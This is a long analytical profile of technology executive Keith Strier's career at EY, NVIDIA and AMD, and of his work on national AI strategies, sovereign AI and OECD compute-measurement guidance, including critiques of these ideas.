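# Keith Strier's career: EY, NVIDIA, AMD and government advice on AI computing

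## Who Keith Strier is, and his years in consulting

Keith Strier is an American technology executive who advised large organisations and later sold them computing equipment for artificial intelligence. Since September 2024 he has been senior vice president of global AI markets at AMD, a US chip designer. He joined from NVIDIA, AMD's much larger rival in AI chips, where he ran the company's work with foreign governments. Before that he led AI consulting at EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting and advisory firms.

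At EY, Strier advised governments on AI, and at NVIDIA he sold them the hardware for it. While at NVIDIA, he also co-chaired an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and the group wrote guidance on how much of this hardware a country needs. He also sat on the committee that advises the US president on AI. This combination of jobs is of interest because, although people often move between consulting, industry and public advice, they more rarely help write the official guidance on a product while working for the company that sells it.

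| When | Post |
|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Co-founds a public-sector health practice at Cap Gemini Ernst & Young |
| 2011–2013 | Global chief digital officer at Deloitte |
| 2014 | Joins EY |
| 2016 | EY's first AI practice |
| January 2018 | Becomes EY's global and Americas AI leader for advisory services |
| 2019 | Estonia and Malta, both EY projects by his account, publish national AI strategies |
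| Between 2019 and 2024 | Vice president, worldwide AI initiatives, at NVIDIA; OECD and US advisory posts |
| September 2024 | Joins AMD |

Most of these entries come from biographies that employers and conference organisers wrote to present him well. They don't always agree with one another.

Three terms recur throughout his career. *AI compute* means the specialised hardware and software that people use to train and run AI models. In training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Running the model means using those numbers to calculate outputs from new input. Both require huge quantities of multiplication and addition, most of which a machine can do in parallel. A *graphics processing unit*, or GPU, suits this work because it has thousands of small arithmetic units. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens,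 which takes the same sort of parallel arithmetic. Compute also includes central processing units, the general-purpose chips in every computer. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, argues that AI agents rely heavily on these too, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AMD's CTO on why agentic AI needs more CPUs*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told a London conference that "compute actually equates to intelligence", according to Moore (2026) in *AMD CEO Dr Lisa Su praises AI promise*. Su has a commercial interest in saying so, because AMD sells compute, but a government minister who believes her will want to know how much compute the country has.

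A *national AI strategy* is a government's published plan for developing and using AI. Estonia's, which the OECD's policy database lists as *Kratikava 2019-2021*, is typical. It includes actions to spread AI among companies and public offices, build skills and research, and adapt the law.

### Labor relations, law, health care, Deloitte

According to AMD, Strier graduated with honors from Cornell, where he studied industrial and labor relations, and earned a law degree from New York University.

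Strier's earliest recorded consulting job was in health care. The Org's *Keith Strier*, an entry in an online staff directory, credits him with co-founding the public-sector healthcare practice at Cap Gemini Ernst & Young. The French firm Cap Gemini bought Ernst & Young's consulting business in 2000 and dropped the joint name in 2004, so the practice must date from those years. The entry also lists him as developing health informatics services at Deloitte. Such a directory is weak evidence, but the claim fits what came next. CPA Canada's *Keith Strier*, an undated biography for an accountants' event, lists him as a Deloitte Consulting partner for life-science clients.

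His best-known job at Deloitte served the firm's own staff. According to CPA Canada, he was global chief digital officer from 2011 to 2013, the first at any Big Four firm, and led the design of workplace technology for Deloitte's 225,000 people in 125 countries. He treated office software like a consumer product, drawing on viral marketing and behavioural science to keep employees using it. A suite of iPad applications he conceived won an industry award, and Apple featured it on its website.

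Webit's *Keith Strier*, a 2019 conference biography, gives his title as "Global Managing Director, Digital Innovation", followed by "Chief Digital Officer" in brackets and quotation marks. AMD now uses only "Chief Digital Officer" for the job. Most likely, the managing director title was the formal one and "chief digital officer" described the job in words outsiders would recognise. The Webit biography also gives a higher figure for the workforce, 250,000.

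### The AI job at EY

Strier joined EY in 2014. Beyond CUDA's *Why the World Needs AMD for Sovereign AI*, a podcast episode with him, dates the firm's first AI practice to 2016. In January 2018 EY announced his appointment as "Global and Americas Artificial Intelligence (AI) Leader, Advisory Services". He would set the worldwide strategy for the firm's AI consulting, covering what it sold, how it described the offer to the market, which partners it worked with and where it invested. This was a commercial job, with responsibility for building a line of business. He also kept his existing post as digital leader for EY's technology-industry clients.

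AMD describes Strier as EY's "first global AI leader", which is a little too broad. TechTarget's *Nigel Duffy* lists another EY executive as global artificial intelligence leader, in charge of how EY itself used AI. Webit calls Strier the "first Global Advisory Leader for AI", which is safer because it limits the claim to consulting.

A 2021 article says Strier had been EY's global AI leader for five years, which is too long if he took the title in January 2018. Five years does fit a count from 2016, when EY's AI practice began. CPA Canada's biography lists him as Americas artificial intelligence strategy leader, a regional title he presumably held before the global one. So he probably led AI work at EY from 2016, and the article applied the later title to the whole period.

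It is unclear how long Strier worked in consulting. In January 2018, EY credited him with "almost 20 years" of advisory experience, which puts the start around 1998. The Beyond CUDA episode notes say he left a 17-year consulting career for NVIDIA. He was still at EY in 2019, so that career would have started in 2002 at the earliest. AMD credits him with 30 years of "global leadership experience", which could include almost any job. None of the three sources gives a starting date. The 17-year figure may exclude an early job or a break between firms.

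### What he argued, and what EY sold

Strier made ambitious claims about AI to clients. "It's now possible to conduct 100 years of thinking in a day," he said in a staff profile, EY's *Keith Strier*, where he also called AI "just math at an enormous scale" and promised companies a "new art of the possible". The idea is that AI not only makes existing work cheaper but also makes feasible tasks that no organisation would have attempted, because they would have taken too many people too long. He applied this idea to governments too. In the 2018 announcement he qualified his claims, saying that AI's highest value is "to augment, not replace, human performance".

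A hundred years of thinking in a day is meaningless as a measurement, because nobody specifies whose thinking it is or what it is about. Strier seems to have been more careful with clients. *Developing A Scalable Enterprise AI Strategy* (Yao, 2018) is a June 2018 interview with him on the site TOPBOTS, which lists among the topics how to set realistic expectations with clients and why building AI is not simply more software engineering.

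The pitch was also about trust. In its 2018 announcement, EY credited Strier with its guiding principles for AI design, a "Trusted Algorithm" framework, and Hyper-Automated System Design, a method for combining robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems. The fullest account of such a framework is a 2018 EY brochure, *How do you teach AI the value of trust?*, which opens with a quotation from Strier and lists him first among its contacts. The brochure uses the name "trusted AI framework", not "Trusted Algorithm", but the two are probably the same or closely related, since the same phrase about robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems is central to the brochure. It is unknown how much of it Strier wrote. Cathy Cobey, EY's global leader for trusted AI, also contributed to this work.

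EY argued that conventional software carries out commands, whereas an AI system learns, so its behaviour can change after launch and it can pick up human biases without anyone noticing. EY therefore looked beyond the algorithm to everything around it, including sensors, data, networks and the people operating it. In EY's example, a self-driving bus approaching a stop sign has to recognise the sign, scan its surroundings, work out the distance, check its own speed, calculate the braking pressure and apply the brakes, adjusting as conditions change. A fault at any step can cause a crash even if the AI model works perfectly, so on this view it isn't enough for a company to test only the model.

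From there EY drew three design principles:

- *Purposeful design*: decide how much automation a business goal calls for, given the context and the risks.
- *Agile governance*: keep track of new social, legal and ethical problems and let them change the rules for the system.
- *Vigilant supervision*: go on monitoring and correcting the system after it goes live.

EY explained in a web article under the same title that the adjectives were the important part. Every engineer designs, governs and supervises, but AI requires more of each because it takes over decisions in which people used to weigh law, ethics and social norms as they went along. EY then wanted clients to judge a system on five attributes. It should perform as stakeholders expect, its designers should have found and addressed bias, users should know they are dealing with an algorithm and have a say in it, the data should be secure,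 and a human operator should be able to understand and challenge its decisions.

This is sensible but rather general, with no threshold for acceptable bias or for how well an operator must understand a decision. In April 2019 EY tried to supply numbers with the Trusted AI Platform, a product on Microsoft's cloud that EY (2019) billed as the first of its kind. According to ERP Today's *AI and trust*, the platform scored a system's technical risk from factors such as its purpose and its autonomy relative to human oversight, took account of unintended social and ethical effects, and then assessed how far the client's controls reduced the risk. Strier said at the launch that trust must be "a front-line consideration, rather than a box to check".

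EY stood to profit from some of its own advice. The brochure recommended independent third-party audits of AI systems, and EY is one of the largest audit firms in the world. That is a reason to read the advice carefully, but not to think it wrong, because outside audits are a standard remedy when a company has an interest in passing its own tests. The three principles still appear in EY's *Responsible AI principles* (2024), about five years after Strier's time there.

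### A chatbot and a robot scientist

CPA Canada's biography of Strier lists several client projects, including an internal chatbot for the 50,000 employees of a US cable company. Two others are more striking, but neither is easy to confirm.

One is "the first Facebook Messenger chatbot for a national Red Cross organization". The closest match on the public record is a bot that EY's digital team built for Canadian Blood Services. Strategy's *Canadian Blood Services debuts a chatbot* describes it as the first such bot from a national blood operator and says users picked questions from a menu to find out whether they could donate and what happened to their blood. The article does not mention Strier. Canadian Blood Services is not a Red Cross body, but it took over blood collection from the Canadian Red Cross in 1998, which could explain the label if this is the same project.

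The other is the "world's first private sector robot scientist", a machine meant to automate research from forming a hypothesis to testing it. Academics had already built robot scientists. The OECD describes two university systems: Adam, which ran its own experiments on microbes and took more than 10,000 measurements a day, and Eve, which was designed for early-stage drug discovery. CPA Canada says Strier is "currently leading" the private-sector project but names no client and reports no result, so his version remains only a plan. The goal now looks more realistic. Nature Asia (2026) reported that two teams published AI systems for scientific discovery in *Nature* in May 2026, and that one of the systems identified possible new drug targets, although both teams stressed that a human scientist stays involved.

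### Estonia and Malta

The government work is better documented, at least for Estonia. In 2018 the Estonian government set up an expert group, led by its chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, to draft an action plan for AI. Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) lists Strier as a member of the group and AI leader at EY Global Advisory, along with two colleagues from EY's Baltic office. It also records that EY supported the group's work and prepared the report. This is the strongest evidence that Strier advised a government during his consulting years, because it comes from the client.

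EY's *How does a small nation realize big plans in AI?* divides the job into three parts: running the taskforce's day-to-day programme, briefing it on developments elsewhere, and helping the government choose a law firm for the legal work. Nobody has published an account of what Strier personally contributed.

The Estonians called their AI applications *kratts*, after a creature of folklore that works for its master and does harm if left unattended. By May 2019 the public sector was using or testing 16 of them, for tasks such as matching the unemployed with vacancies and checking remotely whether farmers had mown their meadows. The taskforce advised running many pilot projects before writing a long-term strategy. It thought amendments to existing laws, mainly on liability, would be enough without a separate AI law.

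It was much less enthusiastic than Strier's sales pitch. The taskforce judged the scope and usefulness of AI in Estonia "currently limited", warned that the technology might bring no immediate economic gain, and noted that every public-sector system then in use only helped officials make decisions. It argued for acting anyway, on the grounds that a country that waited for AI to mature would fall behind those that already had experience with it.

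The report and EY's own account differ on whether to set priorities. Strier told EY's writers that the great difficulty with AI is that it "intersects with every facet of society and government", and EY concluded that prioritisation and focus are critical. The taskforce concluded that picking a few priority areas in the public sector would be a mistake, and that the state should back as many projects in as many fields as it could. Strier may have agreed with this by the end, or the Estonians may have overruled their consultants, but either way the plan was not simply EY's view.

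Estonia based its national AI strategy on the group's proposals, according to the OECD's *Estonia AI Strategy Report* (2019), and its Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications committed at least €10 million to the strategy for 2019–2021.

The evidence for Strier's role in Malta's AI strategy is weaker. The Beyond CUDA episode notes list it with Estonia's as one he worked on, but *Malta: The Ultimate AI Launchpad* (Malta.AI Taskforce, 2019) does not name him as a member of the taskforce or any of its working groups. The legal and ethical group does include a "Cathey Cobey", almost certainly the Cathy Cobey who led EY's trusted AI work. Malta also planned a voluntary certificate for AI systems that would require an audit by independent experts, and EY was recommending such audits to companies. EY's thinking on trust therefore plausibly reached Malta. Strier may have overseen the work,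 but the Maltese document does not show it.

Malta's digital regulator, the MDIA, later said that over 80 per cent of the strategy's measures were at least partly under way. It also dropped some measures as obsolete and moved the strategy away from what it now regards as a "technology-first approach", as it explains in its *National AI Strategy and Vision Realignment*.

The Maltese plan went further than the Estonian one on hardware. Estonia's taskforce proposed little beyond joining EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme. The Maltese plan called large-scale compute "a foundational element of AI research and development" and proposed a study of the country's needs, wider use of the government's existing cloud service, and a small trial supercomputer on the island. If renting from the cloud cost more than owning machines, demand could move to a national cluster in 2022.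 Strier later urged governments to make the same kind of calculation on a larger scale, through his work at NVIDIA and the OECD.

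## NVIDIA: the AI Nations programme and the case for sovereign AI

Strier was still at EY in 2019 and moved to NVIDIA that year or the next. By November 2020 he had appeared on The AI in Business Podcast's *AI National Infrastructure and Strategy* as NVIDIA's vice president of worldwide AI initiatives, discussing how governments plan for AI and what companies could learn from them. NVIDIA dates AI Nations, its programme of partnerships with governments, to 2019. If Strier launched it, as the Beyond CUDA episode notes suggest, he had probably arrived by the end of that year, though NVIDIA may be counting from government work that began before he came.

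An OECD event biography says Strier also headed NVIDIA's global public sector business and was responsible for both "commercial business and strategic partnerships" with foreign governments. NVIDIA's Brazilian blog describes the partnerships as a way to help governments build AI capabilities and raise economic growth. So a government that wanted NVIDIA's help with planning dealt with the executive who was also responsible for selling it the equipment. NVIDIA was open about this, and his biography listed both roles.

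### How a partnership worked

NVIDIA's descriptions of AI Nations are rather vague. Angie Lee's post *What Is Sovereign AI?*, published on NVIDIA's blog on 28 February 2024, mentions "ecosystem enablement and workforce development". In practice, NVIDIA helped a country get AI hardware, train people to use it, and support the researchers and start-ups that would keep it in use. Training and start-ups matter because GPUs are expensive and go out of date within a few years, so a country that buys them without users wastes most of the money. Both also help NVIDIA, since engineers who learn on its software are likely to ask for its chips later.

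According to Lee, some governments buy and run AI clouds together with state-owned telecoms companies or utilities, while others sponsor a local cloud company that rents computing power to public bodies and private firms. NVIDIA calls the resulting data centres "AI factories".

France is a good example of what a country gets. In 2024, Scaleway, a cloud company owned by the French telecoms group iliad, was building a supercomputer from 127 of NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers, which have eight GPUs each, or 1,016 in total. NVIDIA also supplied the networking and the software for developing and running AI models. The machine was sovereign in the sense that a French company owned it, though the French state did not, and almost everything important inside it came from one American supplier.

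NVIDIA's *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, published in 2026, describes AI agents that the company ThinkDeep built on NVIDIA's platform for France's Ministry of Economy and Finance. NVIDIA says the agents cut the time for a document search from two days to two minutes and saved €2 million for 10,000 employees. That is €200 per employee, over a period NVIDIA does not specify. The saving is small for such a large gain in speed, so perhaps few employees needed these searches, or they did other work while they waited.

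The training side is easier to see in India. Lee reports that NVIDIA was working with the country's top universities to support researchers and developers, while the Tata Group built AI infrastructure with NVIDIA chips and Reliance Industries planned a large language model trained on India's languages. By 2026 Sarvam, an Indian platform running on NVIDIA GPUs inside India, offered models and voice agents for the country's 22 official languages.

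A "national" AI project can be foreign-owned. Lee's Italian example is a supercomputer that Fastweb would use to develop the first language model trained from the start in Italian, but Fastweb belonged to Swisscom, whose majority owner is the Swiss government. Lee does not describe Strier's part in any of these deals.

### The case for sovereign AI

Lee defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". One argument for it is that countries have long built their own infrastructure for transport and communications, and should do the same for AI because it will matter as much to their economies. Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's chief financial officer, made the same comparison with electricity and the internet on NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

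The argument from language and culture is probably the most appealing. Models tend to be worse in languages with little text online, and a foreign company may not earn enough from a small language to fix this. Lee argues that local teams using local data can build models that handle a country's dialects and customs, and that speech models can help revive indigenous languages. Some countries also object to the values in foreign models. *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025), an Atlantic Council brief, quotes Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, who, when launching a model for Southeast Asian languages, complained of "a very particular West Coast American bias" in Western models.

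Control of data is a more practical concern. A hospital or tax office may not be allowed to send its records to servers under another country's law. If the model runs on machines in its own country, the records can stay there. NVIDIA now recommends national models that are "subject only to local laws".

Lee also expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in economic gains and says countries are investing so that they can capture some of them on their own. This economic argument is the weakest part of the case, because Lee doesn't estimate how much of the gain depends on owning the hardware. A country that imports AI services also becomes more productive, much as a country can benefit from lorries without making them. Owning AI factories would bring in some extra income, but the country would have to weigh that against their cost.

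Lee doesn't mention that a foreign supplier can cut a country off. This may be the best argument for sovereign AI, but it would have been awkward for an American chip company to make. *The sovereignty trap*, a critical essay published in July 2024 by DFRLab, an Atlantic Council research lab, accepts that countries have real reason to worry about the United States shutting down digital infrastructure they rely on.

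Only some of these arguments support buying GPUs. To build a good model in a small language, a country needs text and skilled people, who could train the model on rented machines abroad. Keeping sensitive records at home, or guarding against losing access to foreign machines, does require machines in the country. Ray similarly argues that governments have different goals for sovereign AI, and that each goal calls for a different degree of domestic control. A government could therefore accept much of Lee's case without buying as much hardware as NVIDIA would like.

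### What governments bought after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the Beyond CUDA notes, AI Nations launched before both ChatGPT and a change of direction by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, and a "GPU land-grab by governments" followed. By this account, Strier had been selling to governments for several years before most of them were eager to buy.

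In May 2024, DFRLab noted, NVIDIA was describing sovereign AI as a "multibillion dollar" business. NVIDIA said that its sovereign AI revenue more than tripled to over $30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, about 14 per cent of the $215.9 billion total reported by NVIDIA (2026). On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress said that sovereign AI revenue had risen 35 per cent in a quarter and had again more than tripled over the year.

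Some of the $30 billion may be ordinary cloud business outside the United States rather than government spending. Kress said the sales came mainly through regional "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. She mentioned Amsterdam-based Nebius and London-based Nscale, which rent to commercial customers. She listed Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main sources of sovereign revenue in fiscal 2026.

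Strier can't take direct credit for most of this growth either, because he left for AMD four months before that fiscal year began. He may well have built the relationships that led to the sales, but NVIDIA has not published figures that separate his contribution from the general surge in demand for GPUs.

### Did Strier pioneer sovereign AI?

Publicity for Strier sometimes credits him with pioneering sovereign AI, a claim that is hard to support. A Korean speakers' agency makes the narrower, plausible claim that he built NVIDIA's AI Nations partnerships and its sovereign AI business.

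The idea grew out of "digital sovereignty", the older view that a state should control the digital technology it depends on. In October 2023, a coalition at the UN's Internet Governance Forum published a volume on AI sovereignty, whose definition of the term Ray considers the broadest. Huang said in an interview late that year that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that he was not the first technology chief executive to say this, and quotes a similar appeal by IBM's Arvind Krishna. Ray credits Huang with making the term popular through a speech in Dubai in February 2024. Huang remained NVIDIA's public voice on the subject until November 2026, when the company announced his resignation.

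Strier does have a claim to the practice of sovereign AI, because he ran AI Nations, which dates from 2019, well before these speeches. But NVIDIA may have applied the term to the programme in hindsight. In 2024 Lee wrote that AI Nations had helped countries build "sovereign AI capabilities" since 2019. NVIDIA's 2026 article repeats much of Lee's text, including the 2019 date, but drops the word "sovereign" and says the programme had helped countries develop their AI ecosystems and workforce. The company still uses the term with investors, as Kress did on both earnings calls. NVIDIA seems to change how it describes the programme's early years to suit its audience, so the 2024 wording is poor evidence of what Strier called his work in 2019.

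It is also unclear whether Strier wrote the 2024 post. The English version now credits Lee, and Ray cited it as Lee's in April 2025, but NVIDIA's Brazilian blog lists the Portuguese version, *O Que É IA Soberana?*, on Strier's author page. Perhaps NVIDIA first published the post under Strier's name and changed the English byline after he left for a competitor, or perhaps Lee wrote it and the Brazilian office filed it under the executive in charge of the programme. Ray's citation doesn't settle this, because it dates from after Strier left. A copy of the English page from before September 2024 would show whose name was on it then, but not necessarily who wrote it, since communications staff often draft what executives sign. Either way, NVIDIA publicly linked Strier to the argument and the post promoted the programme he led, but it would be a mistake to quote its sentences as his.

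### The objections

Critics say that sovereign AI is mainly a way to sell chips. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, argued in 2026 that Huang was the idea's loudest advocate and that NVIDIA sold the GPUs every such project needs. It called the idea "a sales channel" that the public pays for. Huang had told the United Arab Emirates' AI minister that building a national language model was not very costly or hard.

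As with EY's advice on audits, the seller's interest doesn't make the advice wrong. DFRLab, which also thinks the idea will raise NVIDIA's earnings, says there is "real demand" for digital autonomy, especially in poorer countries. ICTworks overstates its case in saying that the vendor wrote the policy. Nigeria's strategy, one of its own examples, lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon as stakeholders in the drafting, but not NVIDIA.

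NVIDIA says it is a "neutral partner" to every country because it owns no cloud. That claim became less convincing when it started sharing in cloud companies' revenue, which gives it a financial interest in which clouds succeed. On the August 2026 call, Kress described deals in which NVIDIA guarantees a neocloud a minimum income and takes a share of what the neocloud earns above that. She said NVIDIA gets paid "twice", first for the hardware and then from the rent.

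Dependence on foreign suppliers is a harder problem. ICTworks argues that a government's own language model will run on foreign GPUs, in foreign data centres, on terms the government is too weak to renegotiate. Sarvam is an exception on data centres, but the chips are foreign in every case NVIDIA describes. The United States also controls their export. In 2026 NVIDIA could sell certain chips to Chinese customers only under US government licences, and it left China out of its data-centre sales forecasts because it could not predict what would happen. Other governments have less reason to expect such limits, but they can't rule them out.

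One reply is that sovereignty does not require a country to make everything itself. Ray proposes a definition that allows foreign partners as long as the AI follows national law, benefits the local economy, keeps critical uses secure and reflects the country's political values. Similarly, many countries run their own power stations with imported turbines. A country that owns its GPUs can keep using them after a supplier stops shipping, whereas one that rents from a foreign cloud can lose access immediately. But the owner would still need replacements and software updates, so ownership mainly delays the effects of losing a supplier.

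ICTworks also thinks that governments spend too little to matter. It puts India's AI mission at $1.25 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of the $690 billion that the four largest US cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026. This is a strong argument against trying to match the best American models, but a much weaker one against building a voice assistant in 22 languages, which costs far less. ICTworks itself recommends small language models as the solution, so the two sides disagree less about whether countries should have local models than about how large those should be. The risk for a government is that its citizens ignore the local model because a foreign one is better, even in their own language.

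DFRLab worries most about repression. It argues that a state that controls the data and the model can decide what the model treats as true or as a threat, and might train it to flag opposition parties or journalists. China already censors the output of its domestic models. Even a well-meaning government may have a narrow idea of national identity, so a national dataset can leave minorities out. And if governments block data from crossing borders to keep it for their own models, they may increase surveillance to enforce the ban and make it harder for countries to manage AI's risks together.

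Supporters can answer that authoritarian governments don't need the term "sovereign AI" to control information. China was censoring the internet long before anyone used the term, and most of the countries Kress named as NVIDIA's main sovereign markets are democracies. DFRLab accepts that digital sovereignty can support rights as well as threaten them. But NVIDIA's definition doesn't distinguish a government that wants a model in its own language from one that wants to control what the model says. Ray, who also worked on DFRLab's essay, requires that sovereign AI obey the law, but that gives citizens little protection if the law is repressive. Ray also warns against confusing sovereign AI with individual rights, since sovereignty belongs to states.

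## The OECD and US advisory posts: the case for national compute plans

In January 2021 Strier told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that a president or prime minister needs to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. Without those answers, he said, a leader can't know whether the country is making the right investments.

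Strier said this as head of a new OECD task force on AI compute, a post he held alongside his job at NVIDIA.

### A word count of forty strategies

Strier made the argument at greater length later in 2021 in *Computing to win*, an Atlantic Council essay he wrote with Saurabh Mishra, an economist and former Stanford University researcher. They thought governments had become complacent because of the public cloud, the data centres from which companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing to anyone who pays. The cloud had made ordinary computing a utility, and officials assumed that AI compute would also be available when they needed it.

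Mishra and Strier disagreed, mainly because of cost. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had required millions of dollars' worth of compute. Few organisations could pay that much, so a handful of technology companies and elite universities dominated AI research. Such unequal access to AI compute is called a *compute divide*. In 2020, researchers had described one between rich and poor universities, and Strier told VentureBeat that the same divide would emerge between countries.

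Mishra and Strier surveyed forty national AI strategies to show that governments were neglecting the problem. The average strategy had 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.16 per cent, were in sections on compute. That is roughly three-quarters of a page in a 65-page document. They compared this to a national transport strategy that devotes less than 2 per cent of its recommendations to roads and bridges.

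But word count is a poor measure of a plan's quality, because a government can commit to a huge supercomputer in one sentence or write ten pages without committing to anything. Some countries also plan their computing outside their AI strategies. Estonia, for example, is a member of EuroHPC, which has a budget of €7 billion for 2021–2027, so its AI strategy may need only a line about EuroHPC.

Mishra and Strier also went too far in describing the other 98.8 per cent as "vision". Strategies also cover law, skills, data and research, which a country needs to use its computers. Some countries were exceptions to the average, and Mishra and Strier themselves praise France, Norway, India and Singapore for their detailed sections on infrastructure. The survey is decent evidence that most governments had written little about compute, but it doesn't show that they were short of it.

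### What the task force meant to count

The OECD had been planning the task force since at least October 2020. Its concept note, *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020), called for two or more co-chairs and recorded that Strier had "indicated interest" in being one. The OECD wanted to invite chip makers (NVIDIA, Intel and AMD), cloud companies, consulting firms, academics and public bodies that run supercomputers. By January 2021 it was assembling a group of up to 30 people.

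One of them was Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Clark argued that it would be hard to make national policy on electricity or oil if nobody measured them, and that the same was true of compute. Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI policy work, said that some member countries were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". She hoped for a single measure of compute that economists could compare with figures such as income per person and inequality.

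Sources differ on Strier's title. His 2021 essay and his note on how the task force would work both call him its chair, but the OECD lists him as one of three co-chairs. He probably led the group alone at first, and the others joined later. "Co-chair" is the safer description because the OECD had planned to have several co-chairs from the start.

The note, Strier's *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, promised a framework for measuring a country's AI compute, a tool for comparing countries, and a model for judging whether a country had enough. The group would start with data centres and supercomputers that government agencies own, and then add "sovereign clouds", which states run or subsidise for their own citizens and businesses. VentureBeat reported that it would leave out three things:

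- *Military use.* No reason was given, but armed forces rarely publish such figures.
- *Edge devices*, which are the phones, cameras, vehicles and other machines that run AI outside a data centre. Strier thought it impractical to measure trillions of them. He also cited a prediction that 80 per cent of AI compute would move to the edge within a few years, in which case the count would have missed most of it.
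- *The public cloud.* Strier wrote that its capacity was hard to assign to countries because the service crosses borders. He suggested recording how far governments relied on it instead, for example by counting their partnerships with cloud companies.

The decision on the public cloud was the most questionable, because many companies and universities rent their AI compute, and a country that rented a lot would look worse off than it was. Its ministers might conclude that they had to buy hardware. There is no sign that Strier intended this, and he and Mishra told governments to treat cloud partnerships as a complement to domestic machines. NVIDIA also sells chips to the cloud companies, so it stood to gain whether countries bought hardware or rented compute.

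The group also had to decide what made compute "domestic". A data centre in Poland, for example, might belong to an American company and serve customers in Sweden. Strier raised the problem of foreign ownership and foreign location in his note but did not settle it.

### The blueprint

The task force became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, and its main product was the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, first published on 28 February 2023. The blueprint recommends that each government write a national AI compute plan. Strier's three questions are central to it, but the OECD changes their order slightly, asking how much compute a country needs before asking how it compares with others. The new order is better because a country can rank low and still have enough compute.

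The OECD also organises the plan under the three headings that Mishra and Strier had used two years earlier.

| Heading | 2021 essay | 2023 blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Take stock of everything from public clouds to workstations; combine domestic machines with cloud partnerships | Measure supply and demand, forecast both, and keep monitoring them |
| Effectiveness | Science education, retraining, hackathons, open data | Skills, law and regulation, research, cost and rights of access |
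| Resilience | A continuity plan, possibly a strategic reserve of compute, and attention to carbon emissions | Security, location, ownership, supply chains and environmental impact |

On *effectiveness*, Mishra and Strier had warned that more public spending may bring no more public benefit if a country lacks the skills to use its compute.

The OECD dropped some of the essay's bolder ideas, including the strategic reserve and the suggestion that parked self-driving trucks could form a "virtual" supercomputer overnight. It paid more attention to who owns the machines and where the parts come from. Mishra and Strier had recommended a mix of public, private and government-controlled clouds as the best strategy, but the OECD said the right approach depends on the country.

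The blueprint's most useful distinction is between scaling up and scaling out. A government scales up by paying for a few very large systems that can train the most complex models. It scales out by paying for many small ones, so that more students and researchers have a system to use. Thailand and Indonesia, for instance, supported small clusters in several universities. The OECD added that even a good laptop can help close a compute divide.

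The blueprint gives governments no way to tell how much compute is enough. Strier had promised a model for this in his note, but the OECD instead gave governments dozens of questions, such as which industries need AI compute and whether the electricity grid can support it. Answering them all need not produce a number.

The OECD said openly that the reason was a lack of data. Most of its findings are about things that nobody was measuring properly: AI compute as distinct from general computing, the compute used to run models rather than train them, the supply of people with the right skills, and the supply chains for chips. In the February abstract, it said that no country had data on its AI compute. In the June version, it changed this to "sufficient" data, which is an easier claim to defend.

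The Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, shows how hard the comparison is. In November 2022, 34 economies had at least one machine on the list. China had 32 per cent of the machines and the United States 25 per cent, but the United States had 44 per cent of the total performance and China 11 per cent. Neither share is a good measure of AI compute, because the list ranks machines by how fast they solve a set of linear equations and doesn't separate AI from other scientific work. Adding up the performance of several machines is also misleading, since ten small supercomputers can't do the work of one large one.

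Companies have data that they do not publish. The OECD noted that a handful of firms dominate the market and treat data on their customers as commercially sensitive. One large cloud provider, which insisted on anonymity, estimated that its business customers spent 7 to 10 per cent of their computing budgets on AI.

The expert group also ran a survey in 2022, with 118 participants. Only 77 answered the question about access, and 52 per cent of them, about 40 people, reported trouble getting enough AI compute. Cost was the most common barrier. Of all participants, 5 per cent were in Asia and 2 per cent in Africa, far too few to draw conclusions about a divide between rich and poor countries.

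### Counting the cloud after all

The OECD later returned to the subject of public cloud computing in *The geography of AI compute*, which describes a method for counting "cloud regions", the places where a cloud company has data centres, and recording which types of AI chip customers can rent in each. The data comes from the companies' own websites, so the OECD doesn't need confidential information from them. The full method covers nine companies that account for over 70 per cent of world spending on public cloud.

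A 2023 pilot with six companies found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models, four more had compute suitable only for running them, and the other members had none. These figures are much better evidence of a divide between countries than a word count or a small survey.

The method still only partly shows how much compute a country has, because it identifies which chips are available in a place but not how many. A cloud region with a hundred GPUs looks the same as one with a hundred thousand. A country with no cloud region can also rent compute from its neighbour, though it then depends on the neighbour's laws and may get slower responses.

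The expert group has continued. The OECD now also calls it the Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience, a name used in *Farah Hariri*, the OECD's profile of a member from NVIDIA. Strier's OECD profile gives his AMD title and still lists him as co-chair.

### Advising the White House

In April 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed Strier to the National AI Advisory Committee, or NAIAC, which advises the president on AI. He was one of 27 founding members, each with a three-year term. Others came from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, as well as universities, campaign groups and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. Jack Clark was also a member.

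The committee split into five working groups, one of them on international collaboration, according to an event transcript from Brookings (2023). Strier chaired that group in the first year, according to two speaker biographies, one from an OECD event and one from Seoul Speakers. He may have supplied the text of both, but they agree, and the committee did reorganise its groups after the first year, which would explain why he chaired the group only that year.

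NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) has a chapter on international cooperation with five recommendations:

- Expand alliances on AI, with more attention to the Global South and Asia Pacific.
- Promote the AI Risk Management Framework abroad through translations, workshops and technical help. The framework is guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on how organisations should handle AI risks.
- Set up an international coalition on using AI for climate work.
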